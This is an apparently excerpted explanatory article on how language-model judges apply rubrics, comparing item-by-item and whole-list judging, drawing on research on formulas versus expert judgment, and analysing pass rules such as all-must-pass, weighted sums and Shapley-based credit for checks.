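List length can't explain the disagreement, because the lists were almost equally long. The form of the verdict can't explain it either. *RubricEval* uses yes-or-no items, while seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine sets mostly use graded scales. But the methods also came out equal for all three judges on the two sets that use yes-or-no items.

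*RubricEval* used four judges, including GPT-4.1, to choose its items. The judges first read each list in full, and the researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then considered the remaining items one at a time. If all four now agreed on an item, their verdict became the correct answer, and the item went into the easy part of the benchmark.

On those easy items, GPT-4.1's item-by-item verdict was therefore correct by definition, at least the first time. The four whole-list verdicts had conflicted on every item, so at least one was always wrong, and the four judges could average no more than 75%. When the researchers later tested GPT-4.1 on easy items, it scored 95.7% item by item and 79.8% with the whole list, close to what the selection alone would produce. On the hard items, where two other models had determined the answer, the advantage of judging item by item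 was four points instead of 16.

Some of the advantage of rating items one at a time is probably real. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in choosing or labelling the items, and it still did 10.8 points better this way on the easy items and 5.2 points better on the hard ones. This may be an overestimate, since the selection favoured items that models tend to get wrong when they read a whole list. The advantage also varied by task. GPT-4.1 gained 25.6 points on conversations with several turns but only 1.8 on requests governed by standing instructions. On the hard items for those requests, both judges did better with the whole list.

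The selection also makes the two studies easier to reconcile. *RubricEval* kept 3,486 of 20,685 items, or 17%. If both methods do equally well on the rest, an advantage of 7.5 to 11.7 points on the kept items is only one or two points overall. Rao and Callison-Burch would have had trouble distinguishing a difference that small from zero on most of their sets.

The newer judges may also be better at judging each item independently of the others. All three reason by default, and Gemini wrote about 390 tokens of reasoning per item even when it read the whole list. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) partly supports this explanation. In seven of its eight settings, judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy, and the drop was generally larger for a model with 3 billion parameters than for GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model marked criteria as met more often, and the size of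 the increase depended on their position in the list.

But strong models can fail badly too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested recent judges on the work of AI agents. On research tasks, giving the judges two to four items per call instead of one changed their overall scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding tasks, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two items per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. A coding agent leaves behind commands, files and test results, and the judge may have to check a different part of them for each item. Perhaps it checks some items carelessly when it has to rate several at once. Rao and Callison-Burch used no material of this kind.

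Many verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, switching methods changed between 12% and 24% of each judge's verdicts. More than half of these changes were noise that also appeared when the same judge read the same list twice. The rest corrected a verdict about as often as they made one wrong.

Judging items separately took 4.9 times as many requests in that study but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much money, because most of the cost is in the reasoning and explanations, which the judge writes for every item either way. A developer with short texts and a recent model can probably save that money by judging all the items in one request. Separate requests are worth paying for with small judge models or long records of an agent's work. Comparing both methods on a sample with human labels would show which works better for a particular task.

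### One answer at a time

A judge that compares two answers can rate each answer separately, as well as each criterion. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares judging answers side by side to a job interview in which Alice speaks more fluently and Bob has stronger technical skills. An interviewer who sees both candidates together may notice the fluency first and choose Alice.

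PREPAIR has the model write a short analysis of each answer without seeing the other. The model then sees both answers with their analyses and picks one. In the paper's example, a user asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer is friendly but wrong, and has no merits when analysed on its own. The other gives just "4x + 5", which is correct.

They tested this on 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. As a control, they had the judge write the same separate analyses with both answers in view. The table gives accuracy for five of the six judges:

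| Judge | Direct comparison | Analyses with both in view | PREPAIR | Scores each answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

For most of these judges, delaying intuition by postponing the choice did little good unless they also examined each answer alone. In ordinary chain of thought, the judge discusses both answers before choosing, but this didn't help here, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 63.0%. Jeong and colleagues read 100 of the explanations behind wrong choices and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway.

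The final comparison helps on ordinary pairs. Jeong and colleagues tested judges against 1,131 human judgments on everyday chatbot answers and found that judges that scored each answer alone did much worse than those that compared the answers directly. For GPT-4o, the gap was 17 points. Two decent answers may get the same mark, and a judge has to see them together to tell which is better. PREPAIR kept nearly all of the benefit of direct comparison on these pairs, though GPT-4o-mini scored 3.1 points lower with it and GPT-4 scored 2.6 lower. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and even among them, GPT-4o, the most accurate, got only one more pair right out of 319 on the misleading set.

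## Combining ratings by formula in human prediction

After rating each criterion separately, a person still has to turn the ratings into one verdict. They can look over the ratings and decide, or they can apply a fixed rule such as a sum, which is called mechanical combination. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered studies that compared the two methods. In the basic design, the researcher takes an expert's predictions and a formula's, both based on the same data about the same people, for an outcome such as recovery or a return to prison, and later checks which came true more often.

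Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between formulas and human judgment back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

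A formula can also predict well from subjective data. In 1941, Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items required interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment from earlier research. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale placed about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff.

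Doctors' ratings of individual features can also be more useful than their overall verdict. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rating several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings did predict survival. The comparison is a little unfair, because the doctors were rating severity rather than forecasting survival. Still, it illustrates Dawes's main claim that experts know which features to look for but are poor at combining them.

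### Three meta-analyses

Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the standard later count. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which the experts had all of the formula's data, and in most studies they had more. In their summary of the results, Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

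If the two methods were equally good, the wins should have split about evenly. The eight studies that experts won had no obvious feature in common, so they don't suggest a field where experts reliably do better. Neither training nor experience made much difference.

A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies from 56 years of research looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The size of the advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formula each had.

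The best figures for hiring and university admissions come from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples in which both experts and a formula combined information such as test results and interview scores. The table shows the validity of each method. Weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance features of that group, so they predict less well for other groups. The figures in the last column are adjusted for that loss. Those in the column before it apply if the employer or university keeps refining the weights with new data.

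| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, weights refined over time | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the gain in predicting job performance as more than 50%, which is true if the formula's validity is 0.44, but at 0.40 the gain is 43%. For two of the five outcomes, the formula's advantage disappears in a new group. Even for job performance, the gain looks modest as a share of correct choices. With a validity of 0.28, the higher-rated of two random applicants is the better worker 59% of the time, and with 0.40, 63% of the time. An employer who hires hundreds of people a year would notice the difference, but a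 manager who hires two probably wouldn't.

Some of these averages also rest on little data. The average for other academic results includes a sample of 38 students in which faculty ratings had a validity of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. One of the job performance comparisons takes the formula's validity from one meta-analysis and the experts' from another, so the formula and the experts may not have had the same information.

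### The lens model

Why would a simple sum beat a trained psychologist who has the same information? The usual explanation uses the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. The judge can't see the outcome directly, only the data that point to it, as if through a lens. A statistician fits two weighted sums to those data. One predicts the outcome as well as possible, and the other predicts what the judge will say. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, give the resulting equation for the judge's validity:

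r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome.
- R_e is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the outcome. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these data.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's actual predictions and the weighted sum that imitates them. It measures how consistently the judge applies her own weights.
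- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's weights are close to the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums. It is positive if the judge departs from her usual weights in the right cases, for instance because she has noticed something that no weighted sum can express.

Suppose that G = 0.9, R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0. The judge's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and her validity would rise to 0.54. Perfect weights (G = 1) would add only another 0.06. She therefore loses much more validity by treating similar cases differently than by using the wrong weights.

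A low R_s isn't bad in itself, because a good judge may rightly give more weight to work history for one applicant than for another. Any accuracy she gains this way enters the equation through C. In this example, C would have to be about 0.28 for her to match the consistent version of herself, and 0.39 to match the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which C was usually zero or very small.

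Averaging several judges recovers some of the loss but takes more people's time. If four people have these same weights and their lapses are unrelated, R_s for their average is 0.89 and the validity is 0.48, which is still below 0.54.

### Models of judges

The lens model implies that a formula using a judge's own weights could be more accurate than the judge. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. They had read the results of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's judgments and used it to predict the patients' later diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases.

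The formula was built without using the true diagnoses. Its only advantage was that it always gave the same answer for the same scores. Researchers call this method bootstrapping. Dawes reports similar results for graduate students who predicted other students' grades. At the University of Illinois, the model of each judge predicted more accurately than the judge did.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models fitted to their judgments were right about 72%. But some of the ratios had very uneven distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. One ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.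 That figure probably overstates the ratio's accuracy, since Dawes singled it out after the results were known.

### Random and equal weights

A model of a judge might succeed because it captures what she knows, or merely because it is consistent. To separate these explanations, Dawes and Corrigan chose weights at random. They decided only whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction, then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five datasets. They also tried equal weights. The table gives correlations with the true outcome, averaged over the judges or the random sets.

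| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

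Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' own weights added little beyond whether a higher score on each measure should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights did better than either. Mathematically, they must do better than random weights do on average. The random draws favour no measure in the long run, so averaging all the random formulas gives equal weights and cancels some of their errors.

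In the most surprising case, participants estimated a value for each ellipse from its size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after every attempt. The experimenters had calculated the values by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products, so no weighted sum of the features could match them exactly. A plain sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, well above that of the participants' estimates after practice.

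The most striking gap in the table, between 0.19 and 0.48 for faculty ratings, is less certain than the others. The 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. A correlation from so few people could easily be off by 0.4.

Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights when researchers had too few cases to fit the weights well. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases for each measure. Equal weights predicted better in the Illinois data, which had 90 students and ten measures, or nine cases per measure. Fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric data, which had 78 cases per measure.

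Before adding measures together, a judge has to put them on a common scale. Applicants' scores on the graduate entrance exam ran from about 500 to 800, and their grade averages from 3 to 4. A sum of the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the exam. The usual remedy is to standardise each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Differences in scale may explain why sums of raw scores did relatively poorly in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed.

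Dawes offers a cruder formula for marital happiness, which subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later sample of 27 people, the difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness, although neither frequency alone was a significant predictor.

### When weights matter

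Equal weights lose little because different sets of weights usually put people in much the same order. Suppose that X and Y are two standardised criteria with a correlation of ρ, and that the best formula is X + 2Y. Someone who gets the weights backwards uses 2X + Y instead. The two sets of scores correlate at

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

which is 0.80 when the criteria are unrelated. Equal weights come closer, as the table shows. Its last column assumes that the best formula has a validity of 0.60.

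| Correlation between X and Y | Backward weights against best | Equal weights against best | Validity of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

When the criteria are positively correlated, people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so shifting weight between them hardly changes who ranks highest.

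The first row shows why weights mattered so much in the choice between a streetwise police chief and an educated one, each strong where the other was weak. Shortlists often look like this, because rejecting everyone with a low total leaves candidates whose strengths differ. Equal weights are therefore safer for sorting a large pool of applicants than for choosing between the last two.

Equal weights also work poorly when many of the criteria are irrelevant, because those criteria dilute the useful ones. If one useful criterion is combined with three that are unrelated to it, to each other and to the outcome, the equally weighted score has half the validity of the useful criterion alone.

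Equal weights aren't neutral either. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, asked policymakers what a bullet should do, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. But the two ratings of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave avoiding harm about twice as much influence as stopping power. Someone who merged the two harms into one criterion and kept equal weights would have reduced that influence without noticing.

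### Random weights against hiring experts

Yu and Kuncel repeated the test of random weights with 847 candidates for management jobs, whom a consulting firm had assessed between 1980 and 1999. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared those overall ratings with formulas that used the same seven scores. In one simulation, they applied one random set of positive weights to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

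The table shows correlations with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One random set for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

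A single random set of weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. Changing the random weights from one candidate to the next cut their validity by about half. The psychologists at Company B did little better than this inconsistent method, although they may have known more about the candidates than the seven scores.

The averages and the run-by-run counts aren't fully consistent. In Company B's first sample, for example, the psychologists and the inconsistent weights have the same average validity, yet the psychologists outperformed them in 91.5% of the runs. The best-fitting weights also look better than they would in practice, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates. Neither problem affects the large gap between the psychologists and a fixed set of random weights at Company B.

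These formulas combined scores that the psychologists themselves had assigned, so an employer using them would still have needed psychologists to do the scoring.

### Broken legs and extra information

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to show up in the data used to build it.

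It is hard to tell a broken leg from something that merely feels like one. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten involve a real broken leg, and the formula gets those wrong. It gets 70% of the rest right. An expert who reverses only the ten broken-leg predictions gains ten correct answers. If she also reverses 50 ordinary ones, she spoils 35 that were right and corrects 15 that were wrong, so she ends up with ten fewer correct answers than the formula alone. She would break even at 25 ordinary reversals and do worse than the formula with any more.

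Yu and Kuncel suspect that experts usually exceed such a limit, because a red flag makes a vivid story and people apply it too widely. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg. Such evidence may be more common in other fields. For example, a mechanic who sees petrol dripping from an engine has good reason to ignore a formula based on the car's age and mileage.

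Experts often have more information than the formula but do not always predict better. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors also had personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. They did as well as the equation at predicting women's grades and worse at predicting men's. This result resembles the dilution that Dana, Dawes and Peterson found with unstructured interviews.

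These comparisons favour formulas for combining information that someone has already recorded. They are less informative about cases where the decisive fact is new or hard to record. Extra information may still be useful, since an expert could rate whatever she noticed in the interview, and the formula could include that rating if it proved predictive.

### Doctors against diagnostic formulas

In medicine, experts may do as well as formulas. A review of clinical prediction rules, formulas that estimate how likely a patient is to have a particular disease, found that the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Only a limited number of studies had made the comparison, so this isn't strong evidence that doctors are as good, but it doesn't fit the idea that formulas nearly always do better.

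The conflict with the older reviews is smaller than it looks, because nearly half of the studies in Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis were also ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That argument is weaker when a doctor has to examine the patient anyway and can estimate the risk in a few seconds.

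Two equally good methods can also look different because they use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. In the review of prediction rules, one method often cleared more patients of disease but also missed more real cases, and the reviewers thought different thresholds were probably the reason. Which method is preferable then depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

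Differences in information may also matter. A formula might use age, blood pressure and a few test results, while the doctor can also see that the patient is grey and struggling to breathe. This is much closer to the broken-leg case, where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, than anything in a counsellor's questionnaire. Hospitals may also use a formula that researchers built elsewhere, and Kuncel and colleagues' figures for advancement at work show that a formula's advantage can disappear in a new group.

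Finally, doctors can make their own predictions about patients come true. If a doctor expects a patient to die and stops aggressive treatment, the patient is more likely to die, and the prediction looks accurate. Dawes gives a similar example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table, neglects the table and gets a poor tip. A formula's predictions don't gain accuracy in this way if nobody acts on them.

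### Why people resist formulas

Few professionals have relied on formulas alone. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey of people who assessed job candidates individually. Only 2% of respondents combined the information purely by formula, though almost half mixed statistical and holistic methods. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula for admissions, but all four used it only to screen out weaker applicants before people made the final choice.

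People resist formulas partly because a formula's errors are easier to notice than a clinician's. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious mistakes, although no known clinician had done better on the same task. A formula's mistakes are on record, but clinicians rarely count their own and are more likely to remember a patient they diagnosed correctly against the test scores.

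People also expect too much accuracy. When Dawes reported that a formula's predictions correlated at 0.4 with students' later success and the admissions committee's judgments at 0.2, a dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." The dean apparently assumed that a better method must exist. But much of a 20-year-old's future depends on events that nobody can foresee, however test scores and grades are combined.

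Other objections are moral. Yu and Kuncel cite surveys in which people called mechanical methods impersonal, unfair and unethical. People often object that statistics describe groups, while each patient or applicant is unique. Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment in which a dictator makes you play Russian roulette once and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. You would choose the one with a single bullet, even though you are unique and will play only once.

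That answers the claim that probabilities are irrelevant to individuals, but it doesn't address every moral objection. A rejected applicant may want a person to hear her case, even if the hearing makes the decision slightly less accurate. Dawes thought formulas were ethically superior, and one episode at his own university supports him. When he proposed a points system for allocating fellowship cuts, colleagues told him that human judgment couldn't be systematised. Six months later they adopted a points system because they realised they couldn't defend cutting people's funding on intuition.

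Experts can still contribute when a formula combines the ratings. They can choose the weights and let a computer apply them, or rate the candidate overall and have that rating count as one more item in the sum. Kuncel and colleagues also suggest starting from the formula's result and letting experts make limited adjustments, with a written reason for each, so that someone can later check whether the adjustments helped.

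Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey suggest that people are much more willing to use a formula if they can adjust its results. Participants forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the adjustment they could make mattered little, so they seem to have wanted only some control.

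Small adjustments to a formula's scores do little damage even if they are worthless. The formula in the lens model example, which copied a judge's weights, had a validity of 0.54. If people add random adjustments with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the formula's scores, the validity falls only to 0.53. If the adjustments vary as much as the scores do, it falls to 0.38, about the same as the judge achieved without the formula.

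## Turning a model's checklist answers into a verdict

Once a judge model has answered every item on a checklist, a program can turn the answers into a verdict by a fixed rule, or the model can weigh them itself. The human studies favour the fixed rule, but they mostly tested sums of graded scores. Developers who use judge models choose among at least five options:

- All must pass. A single "No" fails the work.
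- Allow one failure. The work fails at the second "No".
- Weighted sum. Each "Yes" earns points, and the total is the score.
- Fitted weights. A statistical model learns from people's past ratings how much each answer should count.
- The judge decides. The model reads the criteria, or its own answers, and gives an overall verdict.

The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a checklist for the bridge reports has five items: a clear recommendation (5 points), maintenance costs (5), sources (3), a summary (1) and page numbers (1). One report leaves out maintenance costs, and another leaves out the summary and page numbers.

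| Rule | No maintenance costs | No summary or page numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | fails | fails |
| One "No" allowed | passes | fails |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sum with the weights above | 0.67 | 0.87 |

A rule that allows one failure passes the report with the serious gap and rejects the one with two trivial gaps. The weighted sum ranks the two reports sensibly only because someone chose suitable weights.

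Developers who train models with rubrics usually add up the scores for each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total. If a judge gives one criterion a 9 when it is satisfied and a 2 when it isn't, but gives another a 6 and a 5, satisfying the first adds seven points to the total and satisfying the second adds one. Dawes had the same problem when adding exam scores to grade averages.

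### Security reports with planted flaws

The most detailed test of these rules is *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, in which Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judge models grade reports on the security of 12 invented cloud systems. Each system came with an inventory of its settings and two planted weaknesses. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and logging was off, so nobody could tell who had read them.

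The researchers used two correct reports and four flawed ones for each system, for a total of 24 correct and 48 flawed. Of the four flawed reports, one left out a weakness, one invented a weakness, one attributed a weakness to the wrong account, and one exaggerated what an attacker could do. The judge received the inventory, a report and a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was "Yes".

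The researchers wrote six checks per system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another 12 after seeing only the inventories. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged them.

| Form of the rubric | Hand-written checks | Model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, judged as a whole | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, pass at 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

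Both checklists caught every flawed report in all three forms. Changing the judge also made little difference. With Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, and the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%.

Most of the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something the reports didn't need to include. One required a recommendation to close public access to the payroll folder, but the correct reports described the problem without recommending a fix.

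The comparison between human and model authors is unfair because the researchers had defined what a correct report must include, while Opus had to guess it from the inventory. A security consultant in the same position might also have expected recommendations. The experiment does show how much damage a wrong guess about the standard can do, and that using a different judge won't repair it.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that strictness depends on the rubric and hardly at all on the judge. That is probably too strong, because all three of their judges are Claude models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used five judges from different developers to train the same small model on rubrics for medicine and science, and the model's scores after training varied substantially with the judge. The three Claude judges may also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found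 that, on graded criteria, judge models agreed more with one another than with human raters.

The choice of judge model also affected the results in the security experiment when the instructions were vague. The researchers replaced the checks with general 1-to-5 scales for qualities such as completeness and required top marks to pass. Haiku then passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

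### Allowing one "No"

Asgari and colleagues tried a more lenient rule on a larger set of 108 reports, 36 of them correct. The rubric was another model-written draft, with about eight checks per system. When a report had to pass every check, 5.6% of the correct ones passed. Allowing one "No" raised this to 69.4% using the same answers from the judge. Having a model reword the checks over three rounds instead left the figure at 5.6%.

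All-must-pass is harsh because small errors multiply. If check i wrongly fails a share eᵢ of good work, and the errors are independent, the share of good work that passes is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₖ)

Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good work pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of it. The problem is hard to notice by inspecting a single check, which correctly passes 95% of good work. The formula makes the strong assumption that the checks' errors are independent, but across 12 versions of the security rubrics it came within two percentage points of the observed pass rate.

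If one "No" is allowed, the share of good work that passes rises to

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91

But allowing one "No" also lets more bad work pass. Suppose one of the ten checks detects a particular flaw 90% of the time, and each of the other nine fails 5% of all work, flawed or not. Requiring every check to pass catches 94% of the flawed work, while allowing one "No" catches only 34%. If two of the ten checks can each detect the flaw 90% of the time, the figures rise to 99% and 87%. The lenient rule therefore suits checklists in which the important checks overlap.

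The checks in the hand-written security rubric overlap little. For the system with the payroll folder, the rubric catches five flawed reports, four of them through a single check. Those four would pass if one "No" were allowed. The jump from 5.6% to 69.4% is a good reason to reconsider the rule, but it covers only the correct reports. A developer would also need to know how many flawed reports got through.

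### Summaries and answers labelled by people

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two existing datasets with human labels. They used 146 summaries from SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, some of which contradict the original conversation. They also used 160 examples from RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators had marked any invented content. Leaving something out is not an error in either dataset.

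This time Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten. The table also shows balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates.

| Dataset | Rubric | Good work passed | Flawed work caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| | 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| | 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
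| | 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| RAGTruth | None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| | 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| | 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Only the three-check list on RAGTruth did better on average than no rubric, and not by much. The worst check on RAGTruth ruled out conclusions that the source doesn't directly support. It rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, and the annotators had accepted that inference.

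When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses instead of 41.2%. Apparently it could then overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful answer, which isn't possible when every check must pass.

With security reports, by contrast, Sonnet without a rubric passed every correct report and every report that left out a planted weakness. A checklist may be most useful for catching omissions like these, as it was with the bridge's maintenance costs.

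### How accuracy hides a harsh rubric

Developers often test a judge by planting defects in good work, which produces a test set with far more bad examples than good ones. On such a set, a rubric that almost nothing can pass looks excellent. If a share f of the test set is flawed,

accuracy = f × (flawed work caught) + (1 − f) × (good work passed)

The model-written draft for the security reports caught 98.6% of flawed reports and passed 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% and passed 97.2%. (It caught fewer than before because the larger set included omissions that its authors hadn't planned for.)

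| Share of the test set that is flawed | Model-written draft | Hand-written rubric | Fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 90% |

On the second test set, a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the useless draft over the good rubric. Rejecting every report unread would score even higher. Reporting both rates separately avoids the problem.

### Credit and blame for each check

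A developer with a harsh rubric needs to know which checks to remove. Several checks may fail the same report, so counting how often each one fails a report isn't enough. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for the failures among the checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors.

If checks are added one at a time to an empty rubric, a check's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is the one that first turns the report's verdict from pass to fail. Under all-must-pass, only the checks that the judge answered "No" can change the verdict, and each of these is equally likely to come first. If n checks failed the report, each gets a share of 1/n and the rest get nothing. The share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct.

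Here is an example with three checks and four reports:

| Report | Checks answered "No" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, flawed | A | 1 | | |
| 2, flawed | A and B | ½ | ½ | |
| 3, flawed | B and C | | ½ | ½ |
| 4, correct | C | | | 1 (blame) |
| Total credit | | 1½ | 1 | ½ |
| Total blame | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

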